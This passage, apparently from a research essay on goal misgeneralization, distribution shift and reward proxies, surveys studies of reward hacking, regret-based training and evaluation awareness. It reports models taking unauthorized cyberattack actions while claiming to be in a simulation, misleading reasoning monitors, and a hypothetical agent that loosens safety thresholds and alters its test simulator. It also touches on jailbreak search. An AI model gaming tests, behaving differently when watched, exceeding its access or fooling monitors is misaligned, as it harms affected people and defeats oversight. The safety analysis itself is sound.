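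In another example, the agent's own progress caused the shift. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first it was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping raised its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down almost every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

Language models can show the same pattern without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations in which the model's replies are questions about the values of two unknown variables, followed by the value of an expression. When they then gave it 6 + 2 to evaluate, its first reply was "What's 6?". Every example had included at least one question from the model, so the examples fitted the goal of asking at least one question as well as the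 intended goal.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model counterpart of CoinRun. The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training label was correct, but the models learned to choose answers by position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the change, though unevenly.

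Researchers designed most of these cases to produce the failure, so the cases don't show how often it happens. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is more systematic. It tests agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether someone who knows how an agent was trained can predict the goal it will pursue elsewhere.

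### Rare levels that distinguish the goals

The amount of variety needed in training depends on the task, though the 2% result in CoinRun suggests that a little can be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a theory of when ordinary training fails. They call each specific version of an environment a level. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than a stated amount *c*. If the proxy goal is to reach the corner of a maze, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and a maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing.

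Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share at deployment. The dangerous case is α near zero and β near one. Ordinary training maximises average reward over the training levels, so failure in a rare kind of level barely lowers the average. For example, if α is 1%, β is 100%, and an agent pursuing the proxy goal loses half of the available reward in each distinguishing level, it loses 0.5% of the available reward in training and 50% at deployment.

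Training also stops short of the exact optimum. Suppose it can end at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal at deployment but falls short of the best true reward there by more than β*c*. In the proof, a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses no reward in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem shows only that training may end at such a policy, and whether it does depends on the algorithm's inductive bias.

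### Training against a regret adversary

Their remedy is to replace average reward with regret, the difference between the best reward anyone could earn in a level and the reward the policy earns there:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Here θ is the level and *V* is the expected true reward. A second program, the adversary, chooses the levels that maximize the policy's regret, and the policy trains on them. This doesn't require anyone to know what the proxy goal is. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is high in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary supplies more of those mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

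The adversary searches for levels with high regret rather than low reward because some levels offer little reward to any policy. An unsolvable maze, for example, yields the lowest possible reward, but the agent learns nothing about cheese from training on it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best true reward for any mix of levels at deployment. When the policy can observe the whole level, the smallest worst-case regret is zero, because the policy can act optimally in each level. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most ε.

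If the policy can't observe the whole level, the smallest worst-case regret may be above zero, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. The trade-off with accuracy then returns. In the hidden-coin example, the agent minimises its worst-case regret by choosing an end at random when it can't see the coin, so it gets 80% of the coins in training instead of the 92% it could get.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on randomly sampled levels produced misgeneralized goals until α reached about 10% in the maze with cheese in the corner and the task with keys and chests. In the third world, where the cheese was usually on a dish, an α of 1% was enough to prevent them. Langosco and colleagues didn't try shares between zero and 2% in CoinRun, so the threshold there could be below 2%.

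No practical adversary can search every level perfectly. Of the two the researchers tested, the simpler one samples levels from the ordinary training distribution and replays those with the highest estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also randomly edits the levels it replays. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version of both methods produced the intended goal at an α of 1%, where ordinary training failed. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact maximum reward for each level, it was highly robust in all three worlds at every α above zero.

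The best possible reward is usually unknown, so the more realistic versions estimated it from the highest reward the agent had earned in each level. This worked badly in the task with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in that task have few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and the adversary didn't select those levels often enough.

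An adversary also can't select levels that it never finds. When the training distribution had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The theorem covers any mix of levels at deployment, but only levels that the adversary can reach. It also assumes that the reward is correct in those levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. If a learned reward model gave one strange answer far too high a score, every normal answer to that prompt would seem to have high regret, and the adversary might concentrate training on the reward model's mistake.

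### Mixtures of conditional policies

Training can also make behaviour worse in the situations it leaves out. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models to demonstrate this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put the label A or B in front of school science questions and wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the opposite. They trained a small model on equal numbers of both characters' answers until it answered as each about half the time.

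They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training on B instead had the reverse effect. With Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to zero on the other.

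Refusing is an easy way to fail, so the researchers also tried a version in which the unhelpful character gives the option after the correct one, for instance D when the answer is C. Training on A then raised accuracy on A from 0.40 to 0.65 and lowered it on B from 0.40 to 0.15. A model has to work out the correct answer before it can consistently give the next option. The remaining 0.15 presumably comes from questions where the model misjudged which option was correct and chose the correct one by accident.

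The effect didn't depend on explicit labels. In another version, Alice answered questions from one dataset and Bob answered questions from another. Training on Bob's dataset raised accuracy on that dataset from 17% to 34% and reduced accuracy on Alice's to zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the results with a simple model in which training changes only how often each policy appears. Policy *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, which is proportional to the exponential of a score ηᵢ. Gradient ascent on average reward changes the score at the rate

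$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where *r*ᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training distribution and *r̄* is the average over the whole mixture. A policy's behaviour on any other distribution doesn't appear in the equation. The researchers prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward falls to zero.

They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight gains an ever larger lead. Suppose a policy with the proxy goal starts with 30% of the weight, a policy with the intended goal has 20%, and a poor policy has the other 50%. If the first two earn the same reward, then under the equation they have about 70% and 25% by the time the poor policy is down to 5%. The ratio of the proxy policy's weight to the intended policy's has grown from 1.5 to almost 3. In this simple model, a bias that exists before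 reinforcement learning begins can determine which goal wins.

The experiments show that training can improve a model on one set of tasks and ruin it on another without removing the ability to do either. They also weaken the case for frequent retraining as a safeguard. One version used years as labels and a model built from three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

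These experiments are much weaker evidence about ordinary training, because every policy that did well on A had been taught by the researchers to fail on B. If they had included a third character who answered correctly under both labels, that character would have tied with Alice during training on A, and the result would have depended on the starting weights. The experiments don't establish how often ordinary language models contain separate policies of this kind, or whether reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing policies instead of changing them. Barzdukas and colleagues call their construction deliberately simple and artificial, and offer it as a test bed for methods of predicting or preventing such failures.

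### What an accurate world model leaves open

A more capable agent might seem less likely to confuse a coin with a wall, because it would understand its environment better. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of the claim about understanding in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift is either a local intervention, which changes one variable without reference to the others (for example, by fixing its value or adding a constant), or a random mixture of such interventions.

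Suppose the agent makes the best decision under all of these shifts. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, its decisions and the utility function are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect utility. If the agent's decisions fall short of the best by at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may miss weak causal links. An agent with low regret under so many shifts must therefore have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its architecture or training.

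The proof works by finding the mixtures of shifts at which the best decision changes. For example, a doctor might have to choose between two drugs for a ward where a known share *p* of patients have infection A and the rest have infection B. The first drug is better by 4 units of utility for A and worse by 1 unit for B, so its average advantage is 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.2. An observer who saw the doctor switch drugs at *p* = 0.2 would learn that the advantage for A is four times the disadvantage for B. An observer who knows the utility function and sees enough of these switching points can work out the probabilities that determine them.

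If the utility function is unknown, different combinations of probabilities and utilities can explain the same decisions. The first drug's advantage of 4 could come from an 80% chance of an extra cure that the doctor values at 5, or from a 40% chance of an extra cure valued at 10. The doctor would switch at the same point either way. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known and fixed, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, so their theorem can't be used to determine which goal an agent has learned.

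They also prove a converse, that an agent with the full causal model can find the best decision for any utility function over the variables in the model. The same knowledge of coins, walls and monsters would be useful to an agent that collects coins and to one that runs to the wall. To have low regret by the intended utility under every shift, an agent would need a causal model. But an agent can have an accurate model and still have very high regret by the intended utility, because it uses the model to pursue something else.

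The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the rest of the environment, such as classification, so it doesn't strictly apply to CoinRun. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. It also requires competence under a very large set of shifts, and an agent that is competent under fewer may have much less causal knowledge. The theorem does support the claim that a predictor such as a reward model needs causal knowledge. Features and labels from a single environment usually don't reveal which causes which, so without further assumptions no method can use them to guarantee good predictions under every local shift.

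Better knowledge of the world can make a wrong goal more harmful. The sphere agent, for example, did more damage with its skills intact than when it was stuck. Such knowledge can also make the goal harder to detect. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal but behaves in training exactly as its developers intended, because it knows they would shut it down for acting badly. Adding training situations where the intended and undesired goals lead to different behavior would expose the undesired one only if the system failed to recognize those situations as tests.

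## Why deployment of advanced AI may exceed the assumed bound

A developer who keeps a shift-sensitive proxy relies on an assumed limit on the shift, and that limit can fail in different ways. Suppose the company in the invented example assumes that the longer answer will be correct in at least 60% of pairs. If new writers bring the share down to 20%, the shift is larger than the company assumed, and a higher γ would have covered it. If customers start asking for answers in a language that none of the raters could read, the shift is in an unseen direction, which no value of γ covers. Even a small shift within the bound can do serious harm, which the loss function misses if it counts every mistake as equally bad. For example, if the company starts sending out high-scoring medical answers that nobody has checked, accuracy might fall by only one point, but the extra mistakes could kill someone.

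### Outcomes that only a capable agent can reach

A weak agent can bring about few of the outcomes that its reward function scores, so wrong scores for the others do no harm. A more capable agent can bring about more of them, including some whose scores are far too high. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, but a very capable one could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes would risk a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch either trick after noticing it, but there are too many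 possible tricks to list in advance.

Their theorem concerns consequentialist rewards, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. The designer fixes a proxy reward before anyone knows the details of the environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference points. The contemporary value, *V*₀, is the best a policy can do with no information about the environment or the true reward. In the grid example, it is the value of running the grid as people do now. The primordial value, *V̄*, is the best expected true reward from optimizing a reward function that has no connection to what the designer wants. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold *V*† between the two.

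To keep such an agent at or above the threshold, the proxy reward *r̂* must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward *r*\*:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^{\dagger}\,\big\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)$$

The divergence is between two weighted coins with those chances of heads, and *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward at the primordial outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over possible environments. *p*_att is the largest attainability of any outcome.

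The factor 1/*p*_att arises because the designer has to plan for environments that never occur. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and the environment will make only one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to rank acceptable outcomes first in a large share of the groups. If *V*† is 0.5 and *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.01, each group takes about 2.3 bits, or 2,300 bits in all. With an attainability of one in a million, the total is 2.3 million bits, and each comparison by a rater supplies at most one bit.

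Marklund and colleagues consider the real requirement prohibitive. An acceptable outcome for the coding agent is a full history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The formula gives figures that large only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The 2.3 million bits in the example come to about 290 kilobytes, and language models' training text surely contains more information than that about what people want.

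The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another. Real preferences are correlated, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the designer knows how to sort outcomes into categories and every outcome in a category has the same reward. The bound then depends on the attainability of a category. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

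The multiplier in the bound depends on whether the outcomes in a category become attainable together or independently. For example, a category might contain a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they all become attainable together, the multiplier stays at a million. If they become attainable independently, at least one is attainable in about 63% of environments, and the multiplier falls to about 1.6. "Keep the grid running safely" looks like a category that an agent could satisfy in some way in almost any environment, which would make the requirement small.

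When the conditions do hold, the result is worse than error growing linearly in unseen directions, because the agent seeks out outcomes that the proxy overrates. But the theorem covers only a reward fixed in advance and an agent that fully optimizes it. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continually updating the reward from human feedback could reduce the burden. They also note that most current systems stop training early and run with frozen parameters, so they don't explicitly optimize any reward during deployment. They add that nobody has established when such systems are safe.

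They also claim that limiting capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes, which they call Goldilocks' Law. In the theorem behind it, the limit is a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, so it closely resembles a divergence budget. If some of those policies may turn out better than others, then some proxy and penalty strength give an expected true reward above *V*₀, however little information the designer can supply. The gain could be tiny, and the proof doesn't show how to find the proxy or the penalty, or that a developer would find them.

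### How bad an outcome is

The worst-case methods measure error, which doesn't separate a nuisance from a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two fixed points. The baseline value *V*_∅ is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value *V*_⊥ is the value of a future unrelated to what people want, drawn from the probability distribution with the shortest description in some programming language. An agent's performance *V* is η-catastrophic if

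$$V \le V_\varnothing - \eta\,(V_\varnothing - V_\perp)$$

so η measures how much of the gap the agent has destroyed.

In their grid-world example, one square is the most desirable and another the least. Before the agent arrives, people have moved close to the best square, and they would keep moving closer without the agent. The baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 is the value of staying put and 3.7 is expected improvement. The orthogonal value is zero. An agent that lowers the total to 7.7 has done some harm, like a robot that knocks over a vase, but η is only about 0.01. An agent that lowers it to 3.9 has undone half of what people had or could expect.

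The orthogonal value is usually far above the worst possible one. In the building game Minecraft, a world of random blocks would contain none of the city that a player had spent months building. It would also be very unlikely to contain a city the player detests, which in the paper's example has buildings shaped like giant spiders. Only a malicious agent would build such a city. The paper is concerned with an agent whose goal is unrelated to the player's, so the random world is the better comparison.

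*V* is an average over everything the designer is unsure of, so it can obscure a small chance of a large loss. In the grid world, a 1% chance of losing everything and a 99% chance of changing nothing gives η = 0.01, the same as breaking the vase for certain. If the agent raised the total to 8 in the other 99% of cases, its average would be 7.92, which is above the baseline, so the definition wouldn't count its performance as harmful. A developer worried about a small shift with large consequences would need to look at the probability of a large loss as well as the average.

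The paper also gives a reason to doubt the earlier theorem's assumption that the outcomes an agent can attain are independent of what the designer wants. People have shaped the present world and evolved in it, so it reflects their preferences. If outcomes close to the present are easier to reach and more often acceptable, a proxy needs less information than the theorem implies.

### Telling tests from real use

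Developers train and test a model before they release it. If the model can distinguish training and testing from real use, "this is a test" may be true of every example that shaped its behaviour. Real use would then be an unseen direction in the sense of Kostin and colleagues. This feature depends on how the model classifies its situation, so a test realistic enough to be classified as real use supplies some of the missing variation.

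In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and they correctly classified current safety tests as tests. The model therefore has information that distinguishes the two, but a probe can find information that a model never uses, so this result alone doesn't establish that the model's behaviour depends on that information.

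In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Such a model would look safer in tests than it is. He also reported that this awareness had become more common, rising from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning.

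The figures have since risen sharply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, but if a developer ran 1,000 such tests and relied only on those where the model didn't mention the possibility, about 40 would remain. If the model behaved well in all 40, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that its rate of misbehaviour in cases like those was below about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 tests were usable. Even the 40 may not be usable, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

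A model's awareness that it is being tested is harmless if the model would behave the same way without it, a property that cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic asks for this property in its written principles for Claude. It is hard to tell whether a model has it. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to read its models' internal states during audits, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

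METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, had raised the same problem in the spring when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the report mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have made them less sensitive.

### Models that took the real world for a test

The security incidents of 2026 involved the reverse mistake. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards included in Anthropic's products.

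These runs differed from a harmless exercise in one setting, so a small change in the set-up had large consequences. Anthropic's earlier tests had also never included a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with no intended solution within the permitted scope. A developer who measured the shift by how much the starting prompts had changed would have found no shift.

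The incidents were too rare to show up in an average. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or roughly one run in 23,500. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and, apart from a fourth incident it had already identified, found no other case as severe.

The models differed in which facts affected them:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorized it, the model attacked much less often.
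- An internal research model stopped when it realized that its surroundings were real. In most of Anthropic's reruns from that part of the transcript, it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. Making the evidence clearer didn't meaningfully change what it did, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

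The distinction between a test and real use is therefore too simple a description of what varied. Making every exercise look more realistic would have changed the behaviour of some of these models and hardly affected others.

In a separate incident at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time, and the safeguards were again off. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

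When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model may not have believed the statement, which was false in the replay. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Disbelief can't easily explain those cases. The paper also reports similar results in models from other companies.

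This evidence counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and badly otherwise. Mythos 5 misbehaved while stating that it was in a simulation, and telling it that it wasn't had little effect. In Hobbhahn's experiments, awareness of being tested reduced harm, but in these incidents the model used its claimed belief in a simulation to justify harm. Such awareness can apparently either reduce or increase harm.

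A claim to be in a simulation can also mislead a monitor. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled them into treating the events as unreal. But Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and that the cybersecurity safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

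### Evidence that the risk is still low

In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about extending the result to the real world.

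AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, because adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. If greater awareness is the explanation, the attack rate would fall in tests without any improvement in real use.

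Not all newer models have improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Every action in the study was simulated, and AISI had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

The most reassuring outside judgement came from METR in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it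 redacted nothing and METR's conclusions didn't change.

Limited capability makes catastrophe less likely today, but it gives developers no bound on the risk from the next model. If limited capability keeps the risk low, that protection disappears as models become more capable, whichever view one takes of Marklund and colleagues' theorem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that test awareness might be more common than the company believes.

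### Systems that change the data they meet

A deployed system can also cause the shift. Shah and colleagues' tree-cutting agent did this when it became skilled enough to cut down almost the whole forest. Statisticians call predictions performative when they influence what they predict, as when a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to take another road.

Suppose the company in the invented example begins paying its writers according to the reward model's scores. The writers notice the bonus for length and start to pad their answers. Each point of bonus lowers *q*, the share of pairs in which the longer answer is correct, by 0.2. The original bonus of 1.39 therefore lowers *q* from 0.8 to 0.52, and accuracy falls from 92% to 81%. The company collects new comparisons and retrains. Length now barely predicts correctness, so the new bonus is only 0.09, the writers stop padding, and *q* recovers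 to 0.78. The next retraining raises the bonus to 1.28, and the writers start padding again.

These swings gradually shrink, and the bonus settles at about 0.68, with *q* at 0.66 and accuracy at 87%. If the writers responded a little more strongly, so that each point of bonus lowered *q* by 0.25, the swings would grow instead, with the bonus going from 1.39 to −0.19 and then to 1.71. Retraining, the usual response to a shift, would then make the next shift larger.

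Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) show in *Performative Prediction* that retraining generally converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to the curvature and smoothness of the loss. They call the resulting model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data it causes. A stable model needn't be the best one to deploy. In the example, a fixed bonus of 0.05 would still decide every subtle pair in favour of the longer answer, but it would give the writers almost no reason to pad. Accuracy would be nearly 92%, five points higher than at the stable point.

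That result is also the best reply to this worry. When people respond only weakly to the model, retraining converges, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is then close to the best one. A company that retrains regularly also sees how deployment changes *q*, so this direction doesn't stay unseen for long. The reply is weaker for a system that is deployed everywhere at once or whose effects take years to appear. If millions of people gradually came to prefer a chatbot's style because they read it every day, the developer would have no unaffected group for comparison.

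A system trained to earn reward could also learn to cause such shifts deliberately. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender that could raise its score by changing its users' interests instead of serving them better. The paper describes simple tests in which a learner's objective covered only the present step, but the learner could increase its later reward by influencing its future inputs. Adding an outer training loop that selected learners by performance sometimes produced learners that exploited this influence. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that they no longer faced the consequences of their own actions, removed the effect. These toy problems don't show how often commercial systems have such incentives, but they do show that a change to the training procedure can expose an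 incentive that the stated objective seems to exclude.

Marklund and colleagues' coding agent even changes the simulator meant to test it. Such an agent could make its measured shift look small while the actual shift grew.

### People who search for failures

Some chatbot users deliberately look for prompts that make the model fail, unlike natural sources of deployment shift such as a change of season. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safety training. A developer who tests 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 90% chance of finding no failures. An attacker who can try 500,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding one. If the attacker then uses only that prompt, the share of their prompts that cause failures rises from 0.001% to 100%. This resembles the dangerous case in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theory, where distinguishing levels are almost absent from training and nearly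 universal in deployment.

Ordinary users also search for inputs that work, usually without meaning any harm. If a model refuses a certain request 95% of the time and a user tries 20 wordings of it, the chance that the model accepts at least one is 64%, provided the attempts are independent.

Any bound chosen to cover most situations fails against an opponent who searches for failures. If a developer sets γ to cover 95% of the variation seen in training, an opponent can exploit the remaining 5% or find a direction that never varied. Patching a failure helps only until the opponent finds another one. The objection that worst-case methods are too pessimistic is also weaker when there is an opponent, because someone who gains from a failure has a reason to produce the least favourable shift.

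The best reply is that searching takes time, and it has been taking longer. AISI's testers found some way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time needed to find a universal method, one that defeats a model's safety rules in general, rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. An opponent also has to act through the inputs the developer allows, and thousands of failed attempts from one account are easy to notice.

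A determined group can still easily spend several hours searching, and one person who finds a universal method can share it with everyone else. The time needed for the search limits how soon a failure appears, but it doesn't limit the size of the shift once people start sharing the method, or the damage each use can do, which depends on the model's capabilities.

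## Choosing between invariance and cheap proxies

A developer may doubt the shift bound because the agent is very capable or because users search for failures, but still has to decide whether to use the proxy. The decision depends on how much the developer would gain from the proxy, how likely it is to fail, and how bad a failure would be.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a proxy adds a gain *g* on each of *N* tasks, and has a probability *p* of failing at some point and causing a loss *L*. The expected gain is *gN* and the expected loss is *pL*, so the proxy is worth using if

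$$p < \frac{gN}{L}$$

Let *g* be 0.01 and *N* be 1,000,000, for a total gain of 10,000. If a failure would cost 50,000 to repair, the proxy is worth using only if its probability of failure is below 20%. If a failure would cost 100,000,000, the threshold is 0.01%. Whether to use the same proxy under the same shift can therefore depend on how much a failure would cost in that deployment.

The rule assumes that *p* is known, but it rarely is. Fourteen trial deployments without a failure would show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 20%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000, and each trial would have to be a full run of a million tasks under realistic conditions. For large losses, the developer therefore has to rely on an argument that the proxy won't fail, and that argument may be wrong. A developer who is 99% sure that a proxy can't fail, but thinks it has an even chance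 of failing if the argument is wrong, should set *p* at 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% threshold for the larger loss.

The rule also ignores whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given month. It should expect ten failures a month. If the copies fail independently, it will practically never see more than 50 in a month, and a repair team large enough to handle 50 can cope. But the copies share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail may make them all fail. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail in the same month. The average is still ten, but a team sized for 50 failures can't handle 1,000.

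Finally, some losses prevent further decisions. Suppose the company plans 1,000 projects that would each gain 10,000, and a failure would cost 50,000 and put it out of business. Failing in the first project would then also forfeit almost 10,000,000 in later gains, so the threshold for that project falls from 20% to about 0.1%. A 0.01% chance of such a failure looks tolerable in each project, but over 1,000 projects it adds up to 9.5%.

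### When mistakes can be corrected

Tolerating a proxy is easiest to justify when single errors do little harm and the developer can retrain quickly. In the invented example, using length gains 12 points of accuracy when the longer answer is correct in 80% of pairs and loses 12 when it is correct in 20%. Suppose raters judge 20 fresh pairs every day, and the company stops using length if the longer answer is correct in ten or fewer. While the true rate is still 80%, this rule has about a 0.3% chance each day of dropping length by mistake. If the rate falls to 20%, the rule has less than a 0.1% chance of missing the change that day. The company might therefore gain 12 points for months and then lose 12 for about a day before it stops using length.

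*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) gives the general form of this argument. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers then don't have to anticipate difficult cases, because they can train the system on whatever cases come up. The system may do badly for a while after a shift, but it does little total harm before it adapts.

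Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to lose no more, compared with an aligned system, than an amount of the order of

$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

This total grows more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks. If ρ is 1, *k* is 100 and we ignore the formula's constant, the limit is 100,000 over the first million decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and 1,000,000 over the first hundred million, or 0.01 per decision. If retraining took 10,000 decisions instead of 100, the limit over the first million would be 10,000,000. That is ten times the largest possible loss over a million decisions, so the formula would give no useful guarantee.

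The argument's first condition is an accurate objective. Christiano assumes a perfect one in his derivation, because he introduced the low-stakes case to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of making a system robust. Retraining can correct a drifting proxy only if the new labels reflect what people want.

The second condition is that retraining works. The formula has been proven for convex losses, which have no misleading local optima, but not for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, partly because any weakness in the training method would also limit the aligned system used for comparison. That is plausible when the data don't react to the model. But when they do, as with the writers who padded their answers to raise their scores, each retraining can cause the next shift.

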